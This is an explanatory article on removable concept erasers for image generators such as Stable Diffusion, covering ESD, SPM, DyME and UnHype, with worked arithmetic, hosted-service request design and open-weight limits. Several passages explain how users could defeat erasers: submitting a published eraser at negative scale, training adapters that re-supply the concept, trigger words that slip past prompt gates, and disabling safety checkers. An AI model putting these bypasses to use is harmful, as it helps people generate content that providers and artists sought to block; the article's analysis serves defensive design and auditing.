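# Removable concept erasers for image generators: what they protect against when users choose which adapters to load

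## How a removable concept eraser works

Concept erasure means changing an image generator so that it no longer produces a chosen style, person, object or kind of content. Typical targets are nudity, the style of a living artist and copyrighted characters. Some methods rewrite the generator's weights, the numbers set during training. Others put the change in an adapter, a small separate file of extra weights that alters the generator's behaviour only when loaded. An adapter that suppresses one or more concepts is an eraser. Whoever runs the generator decides whether to load the eraser and how strongly to apply it. This is the provider on a hosted service, where users only send prompts to the provider's machines, and the user when the generator has open weights, which anyone can download, run and alter.

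### Noise, prompts and guidance

Most research on erasure uses Stable Diffusion, an open-weight generator that turns a written prompt into a picture. It is a diffusion model. During training, random noise goes into a picture, and the network has to predict that noise from the noisy picture, the caption and the noise level. Generation runs the other way. It starts from pure noise, the network predicts the noise, the sampler removes part of it, and the cycle repeats for a few dozen steps until a picture remains. (Stable Diffusion does all this on a compressed version of the picture, which a decoder expands into pixels at the end.)

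ε(c) is the network's prediction when the prompt is c, and ε(∅) is its prediction when the prompt is empty. Both also depend on the noisy picture and the step, which the notation leaves out. The difference ε(c) − ε(∅) is what the prompt contributes. In *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023) amplified this difference tenfold, ran it through the decoder and could see the concept's style and features in the result.

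On its own the prompt steers rather weakly. The standard remedy comes from Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*. They train a single network to make both predictions, by swapping the prompt for an empty token at random during training, and at each step of generation they combine the two:

ε_guided = ε(∅) + g[ε(c) − ε(∅)]

With g = 1, the guided prediction is the ordinary prompted prediction. A larger g exaggerates the prompt's contribution and makes the pictures somewhat less varied. Suppose that for one coordinate of the picture ε(∅) is 0.2 and ε(c) is 0.5. At g = 7.5, a common setting in the erasure experiments, the guided prediction is 0.2 + 7.5 × 0.3 = 2.45. Concept erasure reverses the sign of the difference ε(c) − ε(∅).

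### The adapter and its scale

Most of a network's work consists of multiplying an input x by a matrix of weights. Write W0 for such a matrix before anyone has loaded or merged an adapter. The adapter supplies a change ΔW, and the layer then uses

W = W0 + sΔW

where s is the scale. At s = 1 the adapter works as its maker intended, at s = 0 the base weights run as if the file did not exist (omission), and a negative s subtracts the change instead of adding it (negation).

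The most common kind of adapter is a LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, developed for language models. They write ΔW as a product BA of two thin matrices: if W0 has d rows and k columns, B is d by r and A is r by k, with the rank r much smaller than either dimension. A square matrix with 4,000 rows holds 16 million numbers; a LoRA of rank 4 for that matrix holds 32,000. Training leaves W0 frozen and adjusts only A and B. B starts at zero, so an untrained LoRA changes nothing. (Hu and colleagues also multiply the change by a constant, α/r, which ΔW can absorb here.)

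Hu and colleagues designed the adapter to save storage. For GPT-3, a large language model, the adapted weights shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes, so an operator could keep one base model and several adapters for different jobs. The operator can also merge an adapter by computing W0 + BA once and storing the sum, so the layer runs exactly as fast as the original. To switch jobs, the operator subtracts BA to recover W0. The adapter is therefore reversible by design, which is convenient when the same party owns the base model and the adapters.

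In *Concept Sliders*, Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023) extended the scale to image generators, with LoRAs that make a person older or the weather worse. Users can change the scale at generation time without retraining. They can also change it while an image is forming. In their experiments, Gandikota and colleagues held it at 0 for the early steps, so that the base model laid out the composition, and switched the adapter on for the rest.

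### What Erased Stable Diffusion trains the model to predict

Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), the method in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, needs the name of a concept and no pictures at all. Its derivation starts from a statement about probabilities. The edited model should produce a picture x less often the more the original model associates x with the concept c:

P_new(x) ∝ P_old(x) / P_old(c | x)^η

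The exponent η sets how hard to push. Bayes' rule replaces P_old(c | x) with P_old(x | c)P_old(c)/P_old(x). A diffusion model's noise prediction corresponds, up to a scaling factor, to the slope of the log-probability, so taking logarithms and slopes turns the statement into a target for the noise prediction:

ε_new(c) → ε_old(∅) − η[ε_old(c) − ε_old(∅)]

If η were 0, the edited model would treat the concept's name as an empty prompt. At η = 1, its prediction for the name is as far from ε(∅) as the original prediction was, but in the opposite direction. In the numerical example, the prediction changes from 0.5 to 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1. Guidance then multiplies this reversed difference by g. If training hits the target exactly and leaves the empty-prompt prediction unchanged, the guided prediction at g = 7.5 changes from 2.45 to 0.2 − 7.5 × 0.3 = −2.05.

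Training uses two copies of the model, one being trained and one frozen in its original state. The copy being trained partly denoises a picture for the prompt c. The frozen copy then predicts the noise in that picture twice, once with c as the prompt and once with no prompt, and the training target is calculated from these two predictions by subtraction. An update moves the first copy's prediction towards the target. Gandikota and colleagues repeat this 1,000 times, one example at a time. They need no data because the training signal comes entirely from the original model's knowledge of the concept.

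The choice of weights to train affects how broadly a concept is erased. One variant, ESD-x, changes only the cross-attention layers, where the text of the prompt enters the network. It removes Van Gogh's style when the prompt names him and mostly spares other painters. Another variant, ESD-u, changes the remaining layers instead and weakens his style whatever the prompt, even when it names another artist. This broader effect is unwanted for Van Gogh but useful for nudity, since many prompts that yield nude pictures never mention it. On 4,703 prompts from I2P, a benchmark of prompts that tend to produce inappropriate images, an automatic detector counted 796 images with exposed body parts from Stable Diffusion 1.4, and 134 after ESD-u with η = 1.

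A larger η erases more of the target concept but also does more damage to other content. At η = 1, the method removed 83% of the nudity and reduced how often a classifier recognised ordinary objects in the model's pictures by 7%. At η = 10, it removed 92% of the nudity and reduced recognition by 34%. Some concepts were only partly erased. After ESD was used to erase churches, a classifier still recognised 54% of church pictures, down from 74%, because the model had stopped drawing crosses but still drew the buildings.

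In *Haste Makes Waste?*, Ziv and Sharif (2026) describe the target as a central building block of later erasure methods, several of which now train a LoRA to match it. Newer generators such as FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.5 predict a velocity, the direction from noise towards a finished picture, instead of the noise itself, but the formula is the same with v in place of ε. Ziv and Sharif found that existing erasure methods worked markedly less well on generators compressed to run in one to four steps. Compression often builds guidance into the weights, and they found that this rotates and inflates the difference between the prompted and unprompted predictions, on which the target depends. A method they designed for compressed models reduced the rate of unsafe images on the fast FLUX Schnell model to 0.046, while none of the earlier methods they tried got below 0.161.

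### SPM and the rank-one eraser

Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *One-dimensional Adapter to Rule Them All*, put almost the same target into a file that users can load and unload. Their eraser is the Semi-Permeable Membrane, or SPM, which they presented at the computer-vision conference CVPR in 2024. In each layer that it touches, it adds one term to the usual product:

y = Wx + (v_reg · x)v_sig

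The regulator v_reg is a vector as long as the input, and its dot product with x measures how closely the input matches the pattern the eraser has learned to detect. The signal v_sig is a vector as long as the output, and it sets the direction in which the eraser shifts it. The resulting change to the weights is ΔW = v_sig v_regᵀ, so an SPM has the form of a rank-one LoRA. It adds about one parameter for every 2,000 in the model. For Mickey Mouse, erasers of rank 2, 4 and 8 did not perform consistently better than rank-one erasers.

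Training freezes the base weights and moves the prediction for the target concept towards that of a surrogate concept, with an extra push of strength η away from the target. The surrogate can be a specific alternative, as when Lyu and colleagues turned Wonder Woman into Gal Gadot and the Joker into Batman. According to the supplement to *One-dimensional Adapter to Rule Them All*, the default surrogate is the empty prompt, with η = 1, which reduces the formula to ESD's. The signal vector starts at zero, and a typical run takes 3,000 iterations.

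SPM also trains the eraser to leave other concepts unchanged, using a method called latent anchoring. Each training iteration samples other points in the space of text meanings, choosing points far from the target more often, and penalises any difference between the model's predictions with and without the eraser. During generation, a gate adjusts each eraser's strength to the prompt.

Anchoring and the gate make the eraser gentler but less thorough. In Lyu and colleagues' comparison on Stable Diffusion 1.4, with Snoopy as the target, SPM disturbed pictures of Mickey Mouse far less than ESD did. The FID, a standard measure of distance from the original model's pictures, was 28 for SPM and 129 for ESD. Yet an image-text model matched only 20% of SPM's pictures of "Snoopy" to the surrogate rather than to Snoopy, against 78% of ESD's. Lyu and colleagues argue that, past a certain point, a lower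 similarity score reflects damage to the rest of the picture, and their sample images do show Snoopy gone. They may be right, but the only samples cited here come from their own work. The thin adapter does not explain the gentleness, because a Mickey eraser trained without anchoring and run without the gate erased much harder and raised the FID for Snoopy from 31 to 104.

In practice, the eraser's strength needs adjusting. The authors recommend doubling it for artistic styles, and they also doubled it for nudity. When they moved the nudity eraser to DreamShaper, a popular derivative of Stable Diffusion, it failed on one of their prompts at normal strength but worked at a strength of 2.

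### A layer small enough to work by hand

Take a layer with two inputs and two outputs, and an eraser for it:

W0 = [[2, 0], [1, 1]],  v_reg = (1, 0),  v_sig = (−1, 0)

Suppose the input is x = (1, 2), the first output coordinate carries the unwanted concept, and the second carries everything else. The base weights give W0x = (2 × 1 + 0 × 2, 1 × 1 + 1 × 2) = (2, 3). The regulator computes v_reg · x = 1, so the eraser adds 1 × (−1, 0) = (−1, 0) to the output. The eraser's change to the weights is the matrix ΔW = [[−1, 0], [0, 0]].

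| What the operator does | Weights acting on x | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Loads the eraser, s = 1 | [[1, 0], [1, 1]] | (1, 3) |
| Omits it, s = 0 | [[2, 0], [1, 1]] | (2, 3) |
| Negates it, s = −1 | [[3, 0], [1, 1]] | (3, 3) |
| Merges it and ships the sum | [[1, 0], [1, 1]] | (1, 3) |

The concept's coordinate falls from 2 to 1 when the eraser is attached and returns to 2 when it is removed. Flipping the eraser's sign raises the coordinate to 3, because the layer then adds what the eraser was meant to subtract. The second coordinate does not change. For the input (0, 2), the regulator gives zero, so the output is (0, 2) in all four cases. Anchoring is meant to produce this behaviour for unrelated prompts.

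Loading the eraser and merging it into the weights give identical pictures. With loading, the recipient has two files, the original weights W0 and the eraser. With merging, the recipient has only the matrix [[1, 0], [1, 1]], which doesn't reveal that its top-left entry used to be 2. Someone who also has the eraser file can subtract it to recover W0.

A real generator stacks many such layers with nonlinear steps in between, and no single coordinate stands for Snoopy. The arithmetic is exact within one layer for a given input, but it is only a guide to how finished pictures will change. Experiments are needed to determine how far negation amplifies a concept in those pictures.

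### Permanent by design, removable by design

ESD and SPM can share a training target but reflect opposite views of what an eraser is for. Gandikota and colleagues designed ESD after earlier safeguards had failed. The first Stable Diffusion shipped with a filter that blocked explicit images, but the code was public, so anyone could switch the filter off. They cite a 2022 tutorial advertised as showing how in five seconds. Stable Diffusion's developers then spent 150,000 GPU-hours retraining the model on filtered data, yet it still produced 417 images with exposed body parts on the I2P prompts. Editing the weights looked like a way to make the removal as permanent as retraining would, with far less compute. Gandikota and colleagues claim in their abstract that the erasure "cannot be circumvented even if a user has access to model weights", but in the introduction they say only that users cannot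 circumvent it easily. Users who retrain the model or find prompts that evade the edit could undermine even that weaker claim, but the design at least gives them no separate part to delete.

Lyu and colleagues saw permanent erasure as a drawback because laws and social norms about images change, and because developers keep releasing derivatives of the same base model, each of which has to be edited afresh. By their timings, ESD takes about 0.7 GPU-hours for each concept in each model. An SPM takes 1.2 GPU-hours per concept, once, and in their tests it then worked on several derivatives of Stable Diffusion without retraining. SPM therefore takes more compute than ESD for one model but less for two or more. For 20 concepts in five models, they put the totals, including the time to generate test images, at 24.5 hours for SPM and 70 for ESD. Because each eraser is a separate term in a sum, an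 operator can also load several at once and pick a different set for each country or product. Both reusing erasers and choosing among them depend on leaving the base model intact.

An SPM also works only if the operator chooses to load it. Lyu and colleagues fairly criticise safety checkers that screen finished images as easy to circumvent, but a user who holds the base weights can leave out an SPM even more easily than they can disable a checker. In the ESD paper, the person with the weights may be the one to restrain, whereas SPM benefits a provider who has rules to follow and many models to maintain.

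Whether an eraser is removable depends on how its weight change is distributed, not on the training target. ESD also turns W0 into W0 + ΔW, but it is distributed as the sum. Anyone could train a LoRA on ESD's target and share it as a separate file, and other developers soon did. The sliders paper by Gandikota and colleagues, from the same year and with the same two first authors as ESD, mentions low-rank versions of ESD that let users adjust the strength of the erasure. *Z-Erase* (2026) merges separately trained erasure LoRAs into one without retraining, and *Gaussian Core LoRA* (2026) adds a gate that turns its eraser on or off depending on the prompt. CivitAI, a site where people share image models, says that it trains SPMs for separate concepts and merges them into one for the generator it hosts.

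## Hosted services that load the eraser on every request

Users of a hosted service hold neither the base weights nor the eraser files, so they cannot run one without the other unless the provider's software allows it. That depends on what a request may contain besides the prompt. For a single layer, the weights that act on a request are

W = W0 + Σ_c s_c γ_c(p) ΔW_c + Σ_u t_u ΔW_u

The first sum covers the provider's erasers. The provider sets the scale s_c for each concept c, and a gate computes the strength γ_c(p), normally between 0 and 1, from the prompt p. The second sum covers adapters that the user adds, each with a scale t_u. Loading is enforced if the user cannot change W0, s_c or ΔW_c. The user still chooses p and often the whole second sum.

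### One request, from prompt to picture

Suppose a provider has promised to keep Van Gogh's style out of its pictures. A user sends a request with the prompt "The swirling night sky above the village, in the style of Van Gogh", the name of a base model, the address of a watercolour LoRA, and a scale for that LoRA.

The provider first chooses which base weights the server runs. If it offers several derivatives of Stable Diffusion, it has to pair each with an eraser that works on it, at a suitable scale. The nudity SPM, for example, needed double strength on DreamShaper. If users are allowed to supply their own base weights (W0), they can pick a model on which the eraser does very little.

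Next the server chooses the erasers and computes their gates. The gates depend on the user's prompt by design, but the user should have no other influence on this step. It is safer for the server to read the request first and then attach the erasers itself, with scales from its own configuration. If the provider's erasers were in the same list as the user's adapters, anyone could send the list back without them or with their scales set to 0.

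The server then adds the watercolour LoRA. The user has the most power at this step, because the file and its scale both enter the same sum as the eraser. During generation, a host that lets users vary adapter scales from step to step has to exclude its erasers from that schedule too. A safety checker may then screen the finished picture. It can catch what the eraser missed, provided the user cannot switch it off, but it does not affect the eraser's scale.

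Enforced loading protects against users but not against the provider, who can change s_c for one customer or for everyone. The protection therefore lasts only as long as the provider wants it to.

### How SPM's gate sets the strength

A provider with many erasers does not want all of them at full strength on every prompt, because each one disturbs unrelated pictures a little. Lyu and colleagues therefore compute a gate for each SPM as the larger of two numbers:

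γ_c(p) = max(s_f, s_t),  s_t = |T(c) ∩ T(p)| / |T(c)|

The first, s_f, is the cosine similarity between the vectors that the text encoder of CLIP (a model trained to match pictures with captions) produces for the concept's name and for the whole prompt. The second, s_t, is the share of the name's tokens (word pieces) that also occur in the prompt.

Similarity alone is too weak a signal for a long prompt. For the Van Gogh prompt above, s_f is only 0.46, although the prompt explicitly asks for his style. Both "Van" and "Gogh" occur in the prompt, so if each is one token, s_t = 2/2 = 1 and the eraser runs at full strength.

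The token test can also activate the eraser on unrelated prompts. A prompt for a delivery van contains one of the two tokens, which gives s_t = 1/2, so the Van Gogh eraser runs at half strength or more on a picture of a vehicle. The formula has no threshold, so a similarity of 0.2 leaves the eraser at a fifth of its strength, although Lyu and colleagues describe it as deactivated when relevance is low. When a prompt yields nude pictures without using the word, the token test returns 0, and the eraser's strength depends entirely on similarity.

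*Gaussian Core LoRA* uses a gate with a much sharper edge. It groups example prompts for the forbidden concept into a few clusters and measures how far a new prompt lies from the nearest one. If r is that distance divided by that cluster's limit, the gate is σ((1 − r)/0.2), where σ is the S-shaped logistic function. The gate is 0.99 at the centre of a cluster, 0.5 at its limit and 0.007 at r = 2, so the eraser has almost no effect on prompts well outside every cluster.

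SPM preserves unrelated pictures well, even with several erasers loaded. With erasers for Snoopy, Mickey Mouse and SpongeBob, Lyu and colleagues measured an FID of 21 for pictures of legislators, against 74 for ESD. On 30,000 everyday captions, the FID relative to real photographs rose from 13.24 to 13.26. SPM again erased less strongly than ESD. CLIP matched 26%, 45% and 42% of the pictures of the three characters to the surrogate concept, compared with 60%, 80% and 86% for ESD. On the I2P prompts, a single eraser for "nudity" reduced the number of exposed body parts by 85.3%.

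Lyu and colleagues found that each SPM eraser adds about 0.15 seconds to an image that takes 3 seconds without one. At that rate, a provider running 20 erasers would double its generation time.

### Loading only the erasers that a request needs

Later tests suggest that SPM also erases less as the list grows. Liu, Zhang and Yuan (2025), in *DYME*, set several methods to erase between 5 and 20 everyday categories and then asked for one erased animal at a time. Averaged over five aquatic mammals, a classifier still recognised the animal in 15% of pictures when SPM was set to erase 5 categories, and in 48% when it was set to erase 20. Recognition of other subjects stayed near 90%. ESD kept suppressing the animals, but recognition of everything else fell from 67% to 5%.

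Their own method, DyME, avoids this build-up by leaving most erasers unloaded. The provider trains one LoRA for each concept it may need to erase, and the server activates only those relevant to each request. If the prompt names Mickey Mouse, the erasers for other Disney characters stay inactive. When several erasers are active, the server computes a guided noise prediction with each one separately and averages the results, so computation per step grows with the number of active erasers.

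In DyME's tests, the animals remained recognisable in 8.5% of pictures on average, regardless of how many other concepts the provider had prepared for. The rate ranged from 0.5% for otters to 22% for whales.

Separately trained erasers interfere with each other when they run together, especially if their concepts are similar. Liu and colleagues reduce this with two penalties during training, both of which push the erasers' effects towards being orthogonal, so that one eraser's shift has no component along another's. The first penalises overlap between the shifts that two erasers cause on the training prompts. The second acts on the weights themselves. For eraser i, let

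M_i = W_o ΔW_v + ΔW_o W_v + ΔW_o ΔW_v

where W_v and W_o are the value and output matrices of a cross-attention layer. If M_iᵀM_j + M_jᵀM_i = 0, the two shifts are orthogonal whatever the prompt. The proof works when both erasers receive the same picture features. In a deep network those features drift apart after the first altered layers, so the guarantee is only approximate there.

The first penalty accounts for most of the reduction in failures. On prompts naming two erased concepts, at least one remained in 2% of DyME's pictures with both penalties, 8.5% without the second, 34.5% without the first, and 40% without either. On prompts naming five concepts, the rate with both penalties was 6%.

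In the main comparisons, DyME's preservation scores equal the unmodified model's to the last digit, because a prompt about something else activates no eraser and the unmodified model draws the picture. These scores assume that the server always correctly identifies the concepts in a prompt. It did in the experiments, where the prompts followed a fixed template, "a photo of the" plus the concept's name, which Liu and colleagues chose partly because it makes the relevant erasers easy to identify. Real prompts vary more, and a wrong choice does more harm than with SPM. If DyME's server misses a concept, the request runs on the unmodified model, whereas a low gate in SPM still leaves part of the eraser running.

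Liu and colleagues also describe the set of concepts to erase as "user-specified". This suits a customer who wants to keep certain characters out of an advertisement. But if the provider has promised to erase certain concepts, its server has to specify them, because a requester could otherwise specify none.

Broad categories are the other weak point. The benchmark that Liu and colleagues built groups 300 characters into series and brands, with up to 62 characters under a single heading. For small brands, a forbidden character appeared in 6.5% of DyME's pictures, and for large ones in 51%. Averaging may be part of the cause. If N erasers each contribute an independent shift, the average contains only 1/N of each, which seems to be enough with five erasers but may not be with 62. MACE, an older method that merges its erasers into the weights, got the large-brand figure down to 4.5%, but recognition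 of other brands fell from 7.5% to 2.5%. (The unmodified model's own score of 7.5% shows how hard that test is.)

### Generating the eraser from the prompt

In *UnHype* (Wójcik, Petrenko and colleagues, 2026), the provider trains a single hypernetwork instead of keeping a library of erasers. This extra network takes the CLIP vector of the prompt and outputs the weights of a LoRA. The LoRA should suppress the concept if the prompt is forbidden and be close to zero otherwise. One computation, run once before denoising begins, therefore determines both which eraser is applied and how strongly.

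The obvious way to train such a network would be to make a finished eraser for every concept and have the network imitate them. Wójcik and colleagues wanted to avoid making those erasers. They give the hypernetwork H a second input, a step number s, and train it to reproduce the path that ordinary LoRA training would take. At a random step they require

H(c, s+1) − H(c, s) ≈ −η∇L

where L is the erasure loss at the current LoRA weights and η here is a learning rate. The loss has the same form as SPM's. At generation time the server asks only for the last step, 300. A second penalty keeps the output near zero for concepts that the provider wants to preserve.

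UnHype reports that on the I2P prompts, the number of detected body parts fell from 743 to 8 on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and from 605 to 32 on the newer FLUX.1 dev. After a single hypernetwork erased 100 celebrities, a face detector recognised them in 0.46% of pictures, while it still recognised 100 other public figures in 86% of theirs. In a test that removed ten object classes at once, a classifier recognised the erased objects in 3% of UnHype's pictures and 53% of SPM's. SPM removed cassette players completely but did not remove golf balls at all. Image generation took 5.8% longer than with the unmodified model, compared with 4.6% longer for an ordinary LoRA.

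Wójcik and colleagues also claim that the hypernetwork generalises to synonyms absent from its training. But the test synonyms for aeroplanes, "aircraft", "plane" and "jet", all appear among the training concepts, so they don't support the claim. Related terms can also be hard to separate. When the researchers erased particular cat breeds using "cat" as the surrogate concept, suppression spread to every breed, so they switched to "animal".

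They acknowledge that the nudity eraser also partly alters harmless pictures, such as those of nude-coloured lipstick, naked mole rats and anatomy textbooks, because it responds to the word as well as the meaning. A provider can reduce these errors with a milder eraser, but it will miss more of what the provider wants to stop. Users can't choose that balance when loading is enforced, which is a real disadvantage for anyone who illustrates textbooks.

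SPM's gate and UnHype's hypernetwork take only text as input, and DyME's selection was tested only on text, but many hosts also accept images. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company that passes requests to image generators, documents a generator that accepts up to eight reference images. If the forbidden character is in a reference image and the prompt reads "the same figure on a beach", little in the prompt would trigger a text gate. A provider could caption the reference images and add the captions to the gate's input, or run its erasers at full strength whenever a request includes an image.

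### What callers can already change

According to their documentation, hosted services commonly let callers use a request to add LoRAs, set their scales and adjust the safety checks.

Replicate runs published models for paying callers. On one image model, requests can load LoRA weights from a URL and set `disable_safety_checker`, which is false by default. Replicate's documentation also describes models published by its users. As of November 2024, one accepted adapter files from any URL, at scales down to −1. Another accepts an extra adapter at scales from −1 to 2, and a third lets callers disable the safety checker only through the API.

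Other hosts are similar. The example request in fal's guide *FLUX 2 Lora* has a list for adapters and a field that enables the safety checker. WaveSpeedAI's *Flux Dev LoRA* has the same two fields, with a scale for each adapter. Cloudflare's settings for another generator include an adapter scale, which defaults to 0.5, and a switch that disables the safety checker. Together AI allows two LoRAs per image and suggests scales between 0.3 and 1.2.

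Black Forest Labs, which develops FLUX, gives callers fewer options. Callers select a fine-tuned model that they trained on the company's service and set its strength between 0 and 2, so they can't use negative values. For one of the company's models, Cloudflare documents a moderation setting that callers can adjust from 0, the strictest, to 5, the most permissive, with 2 as the default.

A host may document a field without honouring it for every account. Still, these hosts have built safety checks that callers can adjust, presumably because false alarms annoy paying customers. The same customers would complain if an eraser spoiled their lipstick advertisements. If a host responded by adding a disable_eraser field, the eraser would still load by default, but any caller could turn it off.

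The adapter and checker settings alone do not give callers access to a provider's own eraser. CivitAI merges its SPMs into the generator it hosts, so callers have no separate scale to change in a request. A gated eraser is harder to merge, however, because its strength varies with the prompt.

### User adapters that undo the eraser's work

Even if a provider never exposes s_c, users can still cancel the eraser through the second sum. In the two-input layer from the worked example, the eraser lowered the output for the input (1, 2) from (2, 3) to (1, 3). If a user submits a copy of the eraser file as an ordinary adapter at scale −1, the total change is ΔW − ΔW = 0 and the output returns to (2, 3), even though the provider has loaded its eraser at full strength. Lyu and colleagues have published their trained SPMs, so a provider that uses those files cannot assume that users lack a copy. If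 the gate is below 1, the user's copy outweighs the provider's and moves the layer past the base weights, in the direction opposite to erasure.

A host that accepts uploaded files cannot prevent this by banning negative scales, because the user can multiply v_sig by −1 inside the file and submit the result at scale +1. Black Forest Labs' limit of 0 to 2 is more effective because the adapters there come from the company's own training service. A provider that accepts uploads could train a private eraser, which users cannot copy, and reject any file that closely matches the eraser with its sign reversed.

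An adapter can also supply the concept afresh, without any knowledge of the eraser. In the same small layer, take a user adapter with the change

ΔW_u = [[0, 0.5], [0, 0]]

It acts on the second input coordinate, which the eraser doesn't use. For the input (1, 2), it adds 0.5 × 2 = 1 to the first output, so the result is again (2, 3). The eraser is still loaded and subtracts the same amount as before. A LoRA trained on a painter's pictures could do something similar across many layers. How often that would succeed against a given eraser needs to be measured on a full generator, and training on top of an eraser needs to be tested there too.

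The gate may make this easier. People who train LoRAs often tie the new style to an invented trigger word, such as "crd tarot style" and "BLKLGHT" in Together AI's examples. If a user ties Van Gogh's style to such a word, the prompt no longer needs to contain his name. SPM's token test then gives 0 and the similarity is probably low, so the eraser runs weakly on a picture it was meant to stop. A provider could run its erasers ungated whenever a request includes a user adapter, but this would damage harmless pictures.

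The strictest provider would accept no user adapters, or only those from a catalogue it has tested. To test an adapter, it would run the adapter with its trigger words and the eraser loaded, then screen the pictures for the forbidden concept. It would also fix the permitted scale, since an adapter that passes at 0.8 may fail at 2. A compulsory check on the finished picture helps because it does not depend on how the concept got in.

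Users who load no adapter can also look for prompts that evade the eraser. Attacks designed to evade erasers this way still produced unsafe images in 2% to 14.5% of cases against *Gaussian Core LoRA*.

### Proving to an outsider that the eraser ran

Users see only the finished picture, as do artists whose styles the provider has promised to exclude and regulators where the host has legal duties. Any of them might want evidence that the eraser was active.

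The simplest test for the eraser is to prompt the service for the erased concept. In Liu and colleagues' results, dolphins appeared in 97.5% of the unmodified model's pictures and in 13% of DyME's. Suppose an auditor requests ten pictures and concludes that the eraser is missing if six or more show a dolphin. If the pictures are independent and both rates are known, the auditor would wrongly accuse the provider less than once in a thousand audits and would overlook a missing eraser about twice in a million. But the audit covers only the auditor's own requests, so a provider could load the eraser for known auditors and omit it for other customers. A blocklist that replaced the word "dolphin" might also pass the test.

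If the eraser's developer digitally signs the file, the host can confirm that nobody has altered it since. A valid signature doesn't show whether the host loaded the file, what scale it used, or which user adapters it added afterwards.

Hardware attestation could cover more of this. Some processors can run a program in a protected area and sign a fingerprint of the loaded code. An outsider who knows the expected fingerprint can check that a reply came from that code. For an eraser, the fingerprint would have to cover the base weights, the eraser file, the scale, the gate and the rules for user adapters. If the scale is in a settings file outside the fingerprint, an operator can set it to 0 and the attestation still passes.

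Such a scheme has to cover different components in each design. With SPM, the attested code has to include the gate, because a gate value of 0 turns the eraser off. With DyME, it has to include the code that chooses the erasers. UnHype has no fixed eraser file to identify, so the fingerprint would cover the hypernetwork, and the outsider would also need assurance that the hypernetwork received the prompt the user actually sent.

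## Open weights and the user who leaves the eraser out

With open weights, users run the generator on their own computers and can set s = 0. Every layer then uses exactly W0, so the model produces the same picture from a given prompt and starting noise as it would without the eraser.

Leaving the eraser out requires no training, no pictures of the concept and no more skill than running the model. It usually takes no action at all, because a generator loads an adapter only when someone specifies it. A user who has never heard of the eraser therefore runs the model without it.

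An eraser's test results therefore describe only the runs in which someone loaded it. If a fraction ℓ of all requests for a forbidden concept run with the eraser loaded, and the eraser stops a fraction e of those, it stops ℓe of the total. In the nudity results on the I2P prompts with Stable Diffusion 1.4, e is 85.3% for SPM and 98.9% for UnHype. If only a tenth of the requests ran with an eraser, the overall reductions would be 8.5% and 9.9%, so the better eraser would add only 1.4 percentage points. ℓ is probably lowest for the requests that matter most, because the people who want the concept have the best reason to leave the eraser out.

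Resistance to adversarial, indirect or paraphrased prompts also doesn't matter for users who run the base weights without the eraser, because they can simply type the concept's name. *TEA* (2026) still introduces the threat as misuse through prompts that get past a safeguard, which is a real problem for a hosted service.

### The image filter on the first Stable Diffusion

Developers of open-weight generators had this problem before they had erasers, with the image filter included in the first Stable Diffusion in 2022. In *Some notes on the Stable Diffusion safety filter*, Boykis explains that the software converted each finished picture into a CLIP vector and compared it with 17 fixed vectors that stood for sensitive concepts. If the picture was too similar to any of them, the user received a black image instead, as Boykis did after asking for dolphins.

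Some users did not even have to switch the filter off. According to Boykis, it ran in Diffusers, a software toolkit from the model-sharing company Hugging Face, but the copy that people could download and run directly had no filter, and that copy's documentation only listed forms of misuse.

The filter also did not fully protect people who wanted it. In *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, Rando, Paleka and colleagues reverse-engineered it and found that it checked for sexual content but not violence or gore, so they could easily generate disturbing pictures that it missed. Its developers had obscured the list of concepts and documented the filter poorly, which made it hard for anyone building an application on it to find out what it covered. The secrecy did little to restrain users who could switch the filter off. Rando and colleagues argued that future safeguards should be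 fully open and documented, so that outsiders could help improve them.

### Filtering the training data for version 2.0

Stability AI, the company behind the later releases, then moved the safeguard into the training data. Its *Stable Diffusion 2.0 Release* describes a dataset from which an automatic detector had removed adult content. The company's founder, Emad Mostaque, gave child protection as the reason, arguing that an open model must not learn from both sexual content and pictures of children, according to The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests*.

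A user of version 2.0 has no separate filter to leave out, but the removal of nudity was only partial. Gandikota and colleagues ran the 4,703 I2P prompts through both versions and counted 796 images with exposed body parts from version 1.4 and 417 from version 2.0, a drop of 48%. They used an automatic detector that had a high false-positive rate for one kind of body part. The measurements are from 2023 and the models from 2022, so the results are weak evidence about current generators.

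The data filter may not explain the whole drop either. Version 2.0 also had a new text encoder. Users noticed that adding the name of Greg Rutkowski, a popular game artist, to a prompt no longer produced his style, and some suspected Stability AI of removing artists from the data. Mostaque denied this and attributed the change to the new encoder, whose training data contained far fewer artists and celebrities. A change that large could also have affected how the model responded to the I2P prompts.

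The filter removed so many pictures of people that ordinary users had to work harder to generate people, as Stability AI acknowledged in *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022). Some users protested against what they called censorship. Within weeks the company released version 2.1, which it had trained further on data from a less aggressive filter. Mostaque also told critics that they could add the missing content back through further training, since adding content to a model is much easier than removing it.

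Users who disliked version 2.0 could also keep running earlier versions, and the child-safety organisation Thorn found that many of the people the filter was meant to stop did so. Thorn's *Mitigating the risk of generative AI models creating Child Sexual Abuse Materials* (2024) reports that, two years after the release of 2.0, derivatives of version 1.5 were still the most popular means of generating abuse images in offender communities. Hobbyists and informal groups had made most of these derivatives by training version 1.5 further on adult content. Thorn concludes that the original developers needed to curate their data better, but that this would have had limited effect unless the people who retrained the model had been equally careful.

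### Whether edited weights are safe to distribute

Gandikota and colleagues meant ESD to provide protection that the image filter had not, and they call its edited weights "safe to distribute". Whether that is true depends on what else the recipient can download.

If the unedited W0 is public, publishing an edited copy does not restrain users, because anyone who wants the concept can download W0 instead. This applies to ESD's experiments, which edit Stable Diffusion 1.4, whose weights Gandikota and colleagues call publicly available. Publishing the edited copy is safe in the weak sense that it gives nobody a new ability, but the same is true of publishing a second copy of W0.

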